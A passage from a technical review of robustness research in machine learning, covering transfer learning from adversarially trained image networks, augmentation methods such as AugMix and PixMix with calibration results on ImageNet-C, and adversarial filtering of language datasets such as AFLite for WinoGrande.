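| MNASNet | 60.97% | 95.55% | 41.03% | 95.99% |

ImageNet accuracy explained 97% of the variation in CIFAR-10 accuracy among the robust networks and 79% among the ordinary ones. Kornblith's rule therefore still holds when robustness is constant. All six robust networks were also more accurate than their ordinary counterparts on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

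In the same experiment on larger images, the results were much worse for adversarially trained networks. On Caltech-101, Caltech-256, Cars, Flowers and Pets, the networks trained with a budget of 3 were less accurate than their ordinary counterparts in 29 of the 30 comparisons. DenseNet-161, for example, scored 91.85% on Pets with adversarial training and 94.55% without it.

The evidence for the second part is also mixed. The ordinary ResNet-18 and the widest network with a budget of 3 have nearly the same ImageNet accuracy, 69.8% and 69.7%. In fixed-feature transfer, the robust network did better on seven datasets, by up to 26.5 points (on CIFAR-100), and worse on five, by up to 6.2 points (on textures). It was also far larger, which probably helped.

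### Choice of budget and picture resolution

The best perturbation budget was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but for most other datasets it was about ten times smaller. Salman and colleagues chose the budget with one set of random seeds and measured accuracy with another, so lucky fine-tuning runs do not explain the gains. But someone with a new task would have to try several robust networks, and might lose accuracy by picking the wrong one.

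To explain the differences between datasets, they considered a task in which a single pixel is 0 in one class and $\delta$ in the other, while all other pixels are zero. An ordinary network's features could separate the classes however small $\delta$ is. A robust network has learned to ignore changes smaller than its budget $\varepsilon$, so it would fail to separate them if $\delta<\varepsilon$. Tasks that depend on fine details, such as telling similar birds apart, should therefore need a small budget.

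CIFAR pictures are only 32 by 32 pixels and have to be enlarged for an ImageNet network, which spreads each original pixel over many new ones and leaves no fine detail. Salman and colleagues tested whether this matters by shrinking the pictures in all 12 datasets to 32 by 32 pixels and then enlarging them again. The other datasets then behaved almost exactly like CIFAR. With fixed features from a ResNet-50, the best budget raised accuracy on Pets from 90.9% to 91.3% at full resolution, and from 54.0% to 70.2% on the shrunken pictures. On Caltech-256, the gain grew from 0.3 points to 17.

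Much of the advantage on CIFAR may therefore come from the blurriness of the pictures. An ordinary ImageNet network relies partly on fine textures, which enlarged pictures lack, while a robust one relies more on coarse patterns. An ordinary network trained on blurred ImageNet pictures might have the same advantage with much less computation, but Salman and colleagues did not test one. They found that networks trained on Stylized-ImageNet, whose textures are misleading, transferred worse than adversarially trained networks on every dataset they tried.

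Their results for the widest network also include an unexplained jump. Its fixed features gave 79.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after ordinary training and 89.9% after adversarial training with a budget of 0.01. Spread evenly over a picture, that budget is less than a hundredth of one brightness level per pixel value. It barely changed the network's ImageNet accuracy, and it changed the CIFAR-10 results of the three narrower networks by only −1.6 to +2.5 points. An unintended difference in how the ordinary version was trained seems a more likely cause of the jump than robustness.

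The jump matters because the widest network achieved many of the best robust scores. Without it, the best ordinary network would beat the best robust one on Flowers and SUN397, and the fixed-feature gain on Food would shrink from 3.6 points to about 0.2. The large gains on CIFAR would remain. The jump also casts doubt on the researchers' finding that robust networks transfer better as they get wider while ordinary ones stop improving. With a budget of 0.01, the widest network was effectively an ordinary one, yet it still transferred much better than the narrower ones.

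### Transfer with few target pictures

Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, studied how the advantage depends on the amount of data for the new task. They fine-tuned 14,400 models, starting from an ordinary ResNet-50 or one of three robust ones. They varied how many layers they retrained and used between 100 and 25,600 images from each of six datasets.

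The best robust network, trained with an $\ell_2$ budget of 3, was more accurate than the ordinary one on all six datasets. Its lead was largest when pictures were scarce, and with 3,200 pictures from CIFAR-10 it was about 5 points. Among the datasets, the lead was largest on SVHN's house numbers and KMNIST's handwritten Japanese characters, which look least like ImageNet. The robust network also learned the new task in fewer epochs. A hospital with a few hundred scans seems like an ideal user of such a network.

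However, all six datasets consist of small pictures that the researchers had to enlarge, so resolution may have influenced their results as much as it did the CIFAR results of Salman and colleagues. Medical scans often depend on fine detail. Utrera and colleagues ran one test with larger originals, from Caltech-101, but they removed the fine detail first. The robust network scored 83.7% on shrunken pictures, compared with 79.1% for the ordinary one, and 85.3% compared with 80.7% when the researchers filtered out the finest patterns instead.

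Training the ImageNet network with one attack step gave nearly as much benefit as training it with 20, and would cut the computation from about 21 times that of ordinary training to about twice. Random noise of the same size also improved transfer, though less than adversarial perturbations did. So some of the benefit comes from any training that makes a network less sensitive to small input changes, as it did for virtual adversarial training on handwritten digits.

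They also estimated which training images most influenced each prediction on CIFAR-10. For the robust network, the most influential image belonged to the same class as the test image 78.6% of the time, compared with 55.1% for the ordinary network. The networks' accuracies differed much less, which suggests that the robust one grouped images more as a person would.

In an earlier experiment by Ali Shafahi and colleagues, however, a robust ImageNet network gave lower accuracy on both CIFAR datasets than an ordinary one. Utrera and colleagues attributed the difference to Shafahi's use of an $\ell_\infty$ budget, and networks trained with $\ell_2$ budgets did transfer better in their own tests. But the norm cannot be the whole explanation, because Salman and colleagues found gains on CIFAR with both kinds of budget. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4 on the scale of 0 to 255, ResNet-50's fixed-feature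 accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 78.2% to 93.4%.

### A linear theory of better representations

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training Helps Transfer Learning via Better Representations*, looked for conditions under which adversarial training provably helps transfer. In their model, each of $T$ source tasks has two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and its inputs have the form

$$x=\eta+y\,\mu_t,\qquad \mu_t=Ba_t$$

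where $\eta$ is noise and $\mu_t$ is the signal for task $t$. The signals have $p$ entries but all lie in a space of only $r$ dimensions, which the matrix $B$ describes and which the new task shares. The vector $a_t$ gives the position of each task's signal in that space. The learner first finds a weight vector $\beta_t$ of length at most 1 for every source task. It then extracts the $r$ main directions of these vectors and trains a small classifier on them for the new task. Better transfer means a more accurate estimate of the shared space.

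Deng and colleagues proved that without further structure in the data, ordinary training is already close to the best possible method, so adversarial training cannot help much. It does help in two special cases. Their loss is linear, so the worst attack adds a simple penalty. With an $\ell_2$ budget, the learner minimizes

$$-\langle\beta,\hat\mu_t\rangle+\varepsilon\|\beta\|_2,\qquad \|\beta\|_2\le 1$$

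where $\hat\mu_t$ is the signal as estimated from the task's examples. In ordinary training, $\varepsilon=0$ and the best $\beta$ has length 1 for every task, however unreliable its estimate. With an adversary, the best $\beta$ is zero whenever $\hat\mu_t$ is shorter than $\varepsilon$. Adversarial training thus discards the tasks with weak signals.

Suppose noise adds a sideways error of length 0.5 to every estimate. The estimated direction is then off by about 6 degrees for a signal of length 5 and about 27 degrees for a signal of length 1. With a budget of 3, the learner uses only the stronger signals. It does no better than guessing on the weak source tasks, but it estimates the shared space more accurately. In this way, adversarial training can harm the original task and still improve transfer.

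In the second case, only a few of the $p$ inputs carry signal. An $\ell_\infty$ budget changes the penalty to $\varepsilon\|\beta\|_1$, which sets an input's weight to zero if its estimated signal is below $\varepsilon$. If about $s$ inputs matter, the main term in the error bound falls from a multiple of $\sqrt p$ to a multiple of $s$, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 10,000 inputs of which 10 matter, $\sqrt p$ is 100 and $s$ is 10.

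The theory shows that such a benefit is possible, but real networks may gain for other reasons. In this model, the benefit doesn't require an adversary. Giving more weight to the tasks with strong signals would help in the first case, and the second penalty is $L^1$ weight decay, which Goodfellow and colleagues had found a poor substitute for adversarial training in a real network. ImageNet training also differs from the model because it fits one network to 1,000 classes together instead of solving many separate tasks.

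Deng and colleagues tested whether more data would make adversarial training unnecessary. They trained networks on a tenth of ImageNet, then added pictures from the rest with labels predicted by an earlier network. In fixed-feature transfer to CIFAR-10, ordinary training on the tenth gave 73.0% accuracy. Adding all the remaining pictures raised this to 78.8%, adversarial training alone to 82.8%, and the two together to 87.8%. More data therefore did not replace adversarial training here, although the target was again a dataset of small pictures.

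### Transfer of robustness itself

In *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Yamada and Otani (2022) used the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C to test whether a network that stays accurate in fog or noise on ImageNet keeps that ability on new tasks. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50, two ResNet-50s trained with augmentations designed for corruption robustness, and Swin-T, a vision transformer of similar size without such training. For each network, they measured the percentage by which corruption lowered its score.

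Robustness partly carried over when the networks were frozen. Noise cut the ordinary ResNet-50's detection score on COCO by 36%, Swin-T's by 18% and that of the more robust of the two special ResNet-50s by 16%. When all the weights were retrained, as is usual, Swin-T kept the most robustness in both detection and segmentation. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary ResNet-50 was the most robust of the ResNets, so retraining can evidently erase robustness that a network has learned.

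Yamada and Otani credit the transformer's architecture, which retraining does not change. This may overstate the architecture's role, because Swin's usual ImageNet training includes heavy augmentation such as Mixup and CutMix, and they fine-tuned Swin with different settings from the ResNets.

Yamada and Otani then retrained four of Salman and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-50s for detection and segmentation. The networks trained with larger perturbation budgets scored lower on clean pictures but lost a smaller percentage of their score under corruption. They concluded that adversarial training does not help robustness transfer, because the network with the smallest budget was the most robust of the four on ImageNet-C but the least robust after retraining. But a smaller percentage loss does not guarantee a higher score under corruption. A system that falls from 40 to 24 loses 40%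 of its score, and one that falls from 30 to 20 loses only 33%, but the second is worse on both clean and corrupted pictures. Yamada and Otani did not test an adversarially trained transformer.

### Comparison with newer pre-trained networks

In 2020, the usual alternative to a robust network was an ordinary classifier trained on ImageNet labels. Developers now more often start from self-supervised networks, which learn without labels, or from image-text networks such as CLIP. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) compared seven self-supervised ResNet-50s with one trained on labels. All eight learned from the same 1.28 million ImageNet pictures, without adversarial training. With frozen features, six of the seven self-supervised networks beat the label-trained one on other classification datasets. The best, DINO, averaged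 80.7%, compared with 74.6% for the label-trained network.

That gain of about 6 points is as large as the one from adversarial training. On the eight target datasets that Çağatan and colleagues list, Salman and colleagues' ResNet-50 averaged 66.7% after ordinary training and 72.7% after adversarial training with the best budget for each dataset. The two groups trained the linear layer differently, so their absolute scores are not comparable. Self-supervised networks also train for longer than label-trained ones, so neither gain comes from a comparison at equal compute. But DINO achieved its average with a single network, with no need to choose a budget for each task. It was also slightly more resistant to attack than the label-trained network.

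Many vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, use CLIP's image network to process their images. In *Robust CLIP* (2024), Christian Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned this network so that its output for an attacked picture stayed close to the original network's output for the clean one. They then used it in two such models, LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, without retraining the rest. The models became much harder to attack but did somewhat worse at describing clean pictures and answering questions about them, and fine-tuning with a larger attack budget reduced this clean performance further. The method is designed to preserve the information that the language model already receives, so a gain on ordinary tasks would have been surprising. The same kind of fine-tuning produced the better judgements of visual similarity described earlier, so a robust CLIP can improve at one skill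 while the models that use it get worse at others.

The losses can be much larger when developers add robustness while teaching a network a new task. In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) applied adversarial training to six ordinary pre-trained networks, including two versions of CLIP. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4, two non-CLIP networks lost at least 10 points of clean accuracy on each of five datasets compared with ordinary fine-tuning. A CLIP vision transformer reached only 4.9% on Cars. The attack delayed learning so much that a network might learn almost nothing for 30 epochs on the hardest tasks.

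Ngnawé and colleagues largely solved this problem by gradually raising the perturbation budget from zero during training. The same CLIP network then reached 86.7% accuracy on clean pictures of cars and 58.6% under attack. They designed the method for networks pre-trained without adversarial training because nearly all widely used ones are of that kind, and adversarial pre-training takes a lot of computation.

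None of these experiments compares an adversarially pre-trained network with a current one such as DINOv3 or SigLIP 2, so they don't show whether the advantage found in 2020 still holds. Any advantage would probably be small for users who retrain the whole network on detailed images, since it was already small against ordinary ImageNet classifiers. An advantage is more likely when the new images are few and blurry and the user trains only the last layer.

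## Augmentations for corruption robustness and their effect on accuracy and calibration

Researchers usually make networks robust to corruption with augmentation, which adds random distortions to the training images. Augmentation takes much less computation than adversarial training because it does not require computing attacks on the network, and some versions have raised clean accuracy along with corruption robustness.

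### ImageNet-C and mean corruption error

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced ImageNet-C. Its 15 corruptions include three kinds of noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), four of blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom), four of weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and four of digital damage (contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression). The main score is the mean corruption error, or mCE:

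$$\text{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}},\qquad \text{mCE}=\frac1{15}\sum_{c}\text{CE}_c$$

Here $E_{s,c}$ is the network's error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, which runs from 1 to 5. Dividing by the errors of AlexNet, a network from 2012, adjusts for differences in difficulty between corruptions. If a network misclassifies 60% of foggy pictures on average and AlexNet misclassifies 80%, the network's corruption error for fog is 75%. An ordinary ResNet-50 has a clean error of 23.9% and an mCE of 76.7.

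Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the benchmark's 15 corruptions because networks tend to memorize the specific corruptions they see. In earlier experiments, training on one type of blur was not enough for a network to generalize to others. The benchmark therefore includes four extra corruptions for tuning.

Scores from different papers are not strictly comparable. An ordinary ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7 in the original paper but 78.2 and 80.6 in two later ones, and *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that researchers have prepared the corrupted images in slightly different ways.

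### How AugMix works

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, combined several random distortions of each training picture:

1. Make three copies of the picture. To each, apply a chain of one to three random operations, such as rotating it or reducing its number of colour levels.
2. Average the three results, using random weights that add up to 1.
3. Blend this average with the original picture in a random proportion.
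4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 to make a second altered version.
5. Train the network to classify the original correctly and to make similar predictions for all three versions.

Steps 1 to 3 amount to

$$x_{\text{augmix}}=m\,x+(1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3}w_i\,c_i(x)$$

where $c_i$ is a chain of operations, $w_i$ is its weight and $m$ is the original's share. A long chain of distortions can make a picture unrecognizable, and blending limits this risk while still producing many different pictures. The researchers left out noise, blur and every operation that might overlap with ImageNet-C, such as changes in contrast or brightness.

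The loss in step 5 is

$$L(\theta,x,y)+\lambda\cdot\tfrac13\sum_{j=0}^{2}D\big[p_j,\bar p\big]$$

where $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the predictions for the original and the two altered versions, $\bar p$ is their average and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The second term, known as the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when all three predictions agree. If the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 in a choice between two classes, the divergence is 0.009. If the last probability falls to 0.3, the divergence rises to 0.19. Unlike virtual adversarial training, which uses a similar penalty, AugMix picks its changes at random.

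Most of the benefit comes from varied distortions. On CIFAR-10-C, the corrupted version of CIFAR-10, applying one random chain to each picture cut a wide ResNet's error from 26.9% to 17.0%. Mixing several chains reduced it to 13.1%, and adding the consistency term reduced it to 11.2%.

On ImageNet, AugMix cut ResNet-50's clean error from 23.9% to 22.4% and its mean corruption error (mCE) from 80.6 to 68.4. The comparison behind the clean accuracy gain was not matched for compute, because AugMix processes three versions of every image in each update. The AugMix network trained for 180 epochs, and the paper does not report how long the baseline trained.

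### Calibration error

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues also measured calibration. They sorted a network's predictions by confidence, divided them into bins, and compared the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct predictions. Their root-mean-square calibration error is

$$\sqrt{\sum_i \frac{n_i}{n}\,(\text{accuracy}_i-\text{confidence}_i)^2}$$

where bin $i$ contains $n_i$ of the $n$ predictions. Suppose there are 100 predictions in two bins. The first bin has 40 predictions with an average confidence of 60%, and 22 of them, or 55%, are right. The second has 60 predictions with an average confidence of 95%, and 51 of them, or 85%, are right. The gaps are 5 and 10 points, so the calibration error is

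$$\sqrt{0.4\times0.05^2+0.6\times0.10^2}\approx0.084$$

or 8.4%. Some researchers instead report the expected calibration error, the weighted average of the gaps, which is 8% here. Squaring the gaps gives more weight to large ones.

The table shows results on CIFAR-10, averaged over four architectures.

| Measure | Ordinary training | Mixup | Adversarial training | AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error, clean pictures | 5.4% | 5.2% | 17.3% | 5.1% |
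| Error, corrupted pictures | 29.0% | 23.5% | 27.2% | 12.5% |
| Calibration error, clean pictures | 5.7% | 13.9% | 11.0% | 3.6% |
| Calibration error, corrupted pictures | 23.0% | 11.4% | 11.9% | 8.5% |

Mixup and adversarial training improved calibration on corrupted images but worsened it on clean ones, probably because they make a network less confident about everything. Mixup, for instance, trains on blended images with blended labels, such as 70% cat and 30% dog. Lower confidence helps on corrupted images, where ordinary networks are overconfident, but can leave the network underconfident on clean ones. AugMix improved calibration on both.

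### Other augmentations for robustness

Training on Stylized-ImageNet makes a network rely less on texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) reports that an ordinary ResNet-50 classified a picture of a cat with the texture of elephant skin as "Indian elephant" with 63.9% confidence. The textures in Stylized-ImageNet come from unrelated paintings, so they don't predict the class and the network has to use shape. Training on a mixture of stylized and ordinary pictures improves corruption robustness but usually lowers clean accuracy.

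*Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* (Lopes, Yin and colleagues, 2019) presents Patch Gaussian, which adds Gaussian noise to one random square of each image. The method lies between two older ones. If the square covers the whole image, the result is ordinary noise training, which improves robustness but lowers accuracy. If the noise is strong enough to destroy everything in the square, the result resembles Cutout, which blanks out part of the image to improve accuracy. Because Gaussian noise is one of the corruptions in ImageNet-C, Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues tested a variant with uniform noise, called Patch Uniform. It lowered clean accuracy slightly, even after they had tried 30 settings.

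DeepAugment, introduced in *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020), passes images through an image-to-image network whose internal calculations it randomly disturbs. The resulting images are usually recognizable but distorted in ways that would be hard to design by hand. Its benefits depend on the type of unusual image. On ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, toys and other renditions of objects, DeepAugment had an error rate of 57.8%, compared with 62.8% for a network pre-trained on ten times as much data. On the difficult photographs of ImageNet-A, it classified only 3.5% correctly, compared with 11.4% for the pre-trained network.

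*PixMix* (Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues, 2021) mixes training pictures with fractals and feature visualizations, which are images computed to activate particular units of a network. It starts with the original picture or a distorted copy. In up to four rounds, it then adds or multiplies in either another distorted copy or one of about 19,000 fractals and visualizations, keeping the label the same. On CIFAR-100, including the fractals and visualizations lowered the error on corrupted pictures from 34.1% to 30.5% and the calibration error from 15.5% to 8.1%, but slightly raised the clean error, from 19.9% to 20.3%.

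The next table gives changes in percentage points relative to ordinary training for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The last four methods were designed to improve accuracy. The full AugMix and Patch Uniform results come from the AugMix paper, and the DeepAugment results are relative to Hendrycks and Dietterich's baseline. The others come from the PixMix paper.

| Method | Clean accuracy | mCE | Calibration error, clean | Calibration error, ImageNet-C |
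|---|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | +1.5 | −12.2 | – | – |
| AugMix without consistency loss | +1.1 | −7.2 | −1.1 | −2.8 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | −1.5 | −7.3 | −1.4 | −5.5 |
| Patch Uniform | −0.6 | −6.3 | – | – |
| DeepAugment | +0.6 | −16.3 | – | – |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | −0.3 | −23.1 | – | – |
| PixMix | +1.3 | −12.4 | −2.0 | −5.7 |
| Adversarial training, $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8 | −21.6 | +14.4 | +9.9 | −1.8 |
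| AutoAugment | +1.5 | −4.4 | −2.0 | −4.0 |
| Mixup | +1.2 | −5.5 | +0.2 | −4.7 |
| Cutout | +1.3 | −1.3 | −1.8 | −0.9 |
| CutMix | +1.0 | −0.4 | +0.6 | −2.9 |

Much of the gain in clean accuracy may come from longer training. Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues fine-tuned a trained ResNet-50 for another 90 epochs, but do not say whether the baseline also received those epochs. The baseline's clean error of 23.9% is typical of a ResNet-50 without them. Cutout, Mixup, CutMix, AutoAugment, AugMix and PixMix change pictures in very different ways, yet the six networks all had clean errors between 22.4% and 22.9%, as would be expected if most of the gain came from the extra epochs. Longer training cannot explain the differences in mCE among the six, which ranged from 65.8 to 77.8.

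Plain adversarial training with this large budget made the network much worse on corrupted pictures, unlike AdvProp with its weaker attacks.

### Why some augmentations lower clean accuracy

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Lopes and colleagues, 2019) explained many of these differences by breaking pictures down into wave patterns. Low frequencies form broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies form fine detail. Natural pictures are much stronger in low frequencies than in high ones. Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies, so it does the most harm to fine detail. Fog and changes in contrast mainly affect the low frequencies.

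Suppose a picture has 100 pixels. The left half has a brightness of 100 and the right half 140, and fine stripes raise or lower each pixel by 1. Noise with a standard deviation of 10 changes the measured 40-point difference between the halves by only about 2, but it changes the measured strength of the stripes by about 1, which is as large as the stripes. Fog that brightens the left half by 40 erases the difference between the halves and leaves the stripes intact. A network that relies on the difference between the halves will therefore perform well under noise and badly under fog.

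Yin and colleagues found this pattern on CIFAR-10 in networks trained with Gaussian noise or adversarial examples.

| Test pictures | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% | 96.9% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% | 78.3% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% | 94.6% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
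| Average of 15 corruptions | 77.3% | 82.9% | 81.0% | 86.1% |

Both kinds of training teach a network to ignore fine detail, which lowers clean accuracy because fine detail helps identify objects. Yin and colleagues trained a network on ImageNet pictures filtered to keep only the high frequencies. People could see almost nothing in these pictures, but the network classified over 50% of them correctly. Stylized-ImageNet probably lowers clean accuracy for a similar reason, since texture also helps identify objects in ordinary photographs.

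AutoAugment's rotations and colour changes are less likely to make a network discard fine detail. Yin and colleagues credit the variety of AutoAugment's distortions for its broader robustness. Cutout leaves the pixels outside the masked patch unchanged, which may explain why it improves accuracy without making a network much more robust. When Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues added one wave pattern at a time to test pictures, the Cutout network was about as sensitive to high frequencies as an ordinary one. The AugMix network was far less sensitive to middle and high frequencies and remained robust to low ones.

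Frequency is only part of the explanation, however. When Yin and colleagues trained a network on noise with the same average strength as fog at each frequency, its accuracy in the thickest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%, although they had expected it to become more robust to fog. They suggested that a network can easily learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, which contain most of the information in natural images. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) found in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* that the frequencies a network is sensitive to also depend on its dataset and architecture.

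### Augmentations designed for accuracy

AutoAugment searches for the combination of distortions that gives the best accuracy on held-out ordinary images. Yet it had the best average accuracy on corrupted images in Yin and colleagues' experiments, even without the brightness and contrast changes that overlap with the test corruptions. Work on accuracy can therefore improve robustness, which makes it harder to tell how much credit robustness research deserves for later progress.

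RandAugment uses the same operations as AutoAugment but replaces the compute-intensive search with one strength setting for all distortions. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues tested a related scheme that chose the strengths at random. It lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 80.6 to 76.1 and its clean error from 23.9% to 23.6%, so even unoptimized distortions gave some robustness.

Mixup also made networks more robust to corruption, but Cutout and CutMix hardly did, and on CIFAR-10-C they raised the average error from 29.0% to 30.2% and 30.3%, respectively. The PixMix paper's ImageNet-C result for CutMix may be unreliable, because the appendix lists the same 15 corruption errors for CutMix as for the baseline, which looks like a copying mistake. Mixup and CutMix improved calibration on ImageNet-C, but on the renditions in ImageNet-R they raised the calibration error from 19.7% to 44.6% and 43.5%, respectively.

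### Robustness beyond what accuracy predicts

A more accurate network usually makes fewer mistakes on corrupted pictures too, so a lower mCE may only reflect better general performance. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also computed a relative mCE, which subtracts each network's clean error from its corrupted error before comparing the result with AlexNet's. ResNet-50 makes little more than half as many errors as AlexNet on clean pictures, but its relative mCE is 105, so corruption adds slightly more errors than it does for AlexNet. They concluded that greater accuracy explained most of the improvement in corruption robustness from AlexNet to ResNet. Some later architectures had a lower relative mCE, such as ResNeXt-50, which scored 88.6 despite being only one point more accurate than ResNet-50.

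*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) plotted the accuracy of more than 3,000 models on ordinary test data against their accuracy on many kinds of shifted data, after converting both to a probit scale. On this scale, 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2, which spreads out the differences near 100%. The models often lay close to a straight line. If the line passed through the origin with a slope of 0.7, a model with 97.7% accuracy on the ordinary data would score 91.9% on the shifted data, and one with 99.4% would score 96.0%.

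For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, the line explained 99.7% of the variation in accuracy on CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected test set of the same kind. For fog, it explained 99.0%. Changing a model's architecture, training time or amount of training data usually moved it along the line rather than off it. The relationship was much weaker for Gaussian noise, where the line explained only 44% of the variation. It also failed for tissue samples from a new hospital, where models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored from about 50% to 95%. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) later showed that wrong labels combined with irrelevant features can reverse the trend, so that models with higher clean accuracy do worse on shifted data.

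Miller and colleagues left open whether robustness methods could raise accuracy above the trend. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori et al., 2020) had already tested this on 204 ImageNet models. It defines effective robustness as a model's accuracy on shifted data above what the trend predicts from its clean accuracy, and relative robustness as the change in accuracy on shifted data that a method produces. Suppose a robustness method lowers an ordinary network's accuracy from 76% to 70% on clean images and from 64% to 60% on shifted ones. The trend predicts 57% on shifted images for a network with 70% clean accuracy, so the method has an effective robustness of 3 points. But its relative robustness is −4 points, so users would be better off without it. Few models had positive values on both measures, and none had large values on both.

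That result concerns natural shifts, such as newly collected photographs, but augmentations look better on synthetic corruption. CutMix and PixMix differ by only 0.3 points in clean accuracy but by 12 points in mCE, a gap too large for clean accuracy to explain. It is unclear how much of this advantage carries over to image changes unlike those in the benchmark. PixMix cut the error from 61.0% to 44.3% on a second set of artificial corruptions, but improved by only 3.7 points on ImageNet-R.

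### Corruption robustness in 2025 and 2026

Training on one type of corruption does little for others. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an older Google model, ViT-B/16, on 10,000 blurred or noisy pictures. Despite the title, the blur and noise were not adversarial. Training on the strongest blur raised accuracy on new blurred pictures from 64.9% to 75.3%, while the expected calibration error stayed at about 5.5%. Accuracy on noisy and clean pictures barely changed. The model's internal features also changed little, which fits the narrow improvement.

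Larger models trained on more data have improved corruption robustness much more broadly. Meta's DINOv2 (2023) had an mCE of about 28, less than half that of a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because DINOv2 is far larger and its training included blur and colour changes, which overlap with the corruptions in ImageNet-C.

Augmentations designed for accuracy have spread more widely than those designed for robustness. Mixup, CutMix and RandAugment became common in supervised ImageNet training, including in Wightman, Touvron and Jégou's recipe for ResNet-50. AugMix is available in torchvision, a standard library for image models, but its use has not become as routine. Models trained on very large collections of web images may need little augmentation. The original CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned images, used only random cropping.

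## Adversarially collected and adversarially filtered data for language models

Augmentation gives a model more varied examples. Language researchers have also tried to choose better examples, because many datasets contain accidental clues to the right answer. In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses in SNLI, a Stanford dataset of about 550,000 such pairs, and they often reused the same few tricks, such as adding a negation to make a contradiction. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, found that RoBERTa could predict the label correctly 72.0% of the time without seeing the premise, compared with about a third for random guessing.

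Two techniques are meant to remove such clues. Adversarial filtering automatically discards examples that a simple model can easily solve, and adversarial data collection has people write examples that a current model gets wrong. Either could raise capability if models learn more from the resulting data, or if researchers use the data as a hard benchmark to focus their work on what models cannot yet do.

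### How AFLite works

The best-known filter, AFLite, comes from a project on commonsense reasoning. A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun, such as "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too large." Changing "large" to "small" changes what "it" refers to. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, had crowd workers write 77,000 questions of this kind, nearly all in pairs, and other workers confirmed that about 53,000 were valid. The researchers then filtered them:

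1. Fine-tune RoBERTa on 6,000 of the questions and set those aside. Use this model to turn each of the other 47,000 into a vector.
2. Train 64 linear classifiers, each on a different random 10,000 vectors, and have each one predict the answers to the rest.
3. Score every question by the share of correct predictions among the classifiers that did not train on it.
4. Remove the 500 questions with the highest scores, as long as they score at least 0.75.
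5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until fewer than 500 questions qualify.

In the first round, about 50 of the 64 classifiers train without any given question. If 47 of those 50 answer it correctly, it scores 0.94. This is above the threshold, so AFLite removes the question once it ranks among the top 500. A question that only 30 of them answer correctly scores 0.60 and stays. AFLite took about 70 rounds to reduce the collection to 12,282 questions.

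Le Bras and colleagues describe the aim as finding the subset $S$, with at least $n$ examples, that makes this sum as small as possible:

$$\mathcal R(S)=\sum_{i\in S}\tilde p(i),\qquad \tilde p(i)=\frac{1}{|S|}\Pr\big[\text{a classifier trained on other examples in } S \text{ labels } i \text{ correctly}\big]$$

The sum is the expected accuracy of simple classifiers on held-out examples. There are too many subsets to compare, so AFLite removes the most predictable examples a few at a time. It recomputes the scores after each removal because a clue becomes less useful as the examples that contain it are removed. When Le Bras and colleagues instead removed the same number of SNLI examples in a single pass with a single model, RoBERTa scored 72.1% on what remained, compared with 62.6% after the full procedure.

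They also tested AFLite on artificial data with a known clue. The points lay in concentric circles, which a straight line cannot separate, but three quarters of them had extra features that revealed their class. After filtering, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 83.5% to 50.7%, while the accuracy of a classifier able to learn the circles fell only from 97.0% to 90.7%.

The clues in WinoGrande were subtler than single words. For example, AFLite removed a pair of sentences in which a monkey loved playing with balls but ignored the blocks because he found "them" exciting in one sentence and dull in the other. A model can solve these by matching the positive word "exciting" to the object the monkey loved. AFLite kept a pair in which Robert woke at nine and Samuel at six, and the model has to work out which of them had less time to get ready for school.

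### SWAG, HellaSwag and WinoGrande after release

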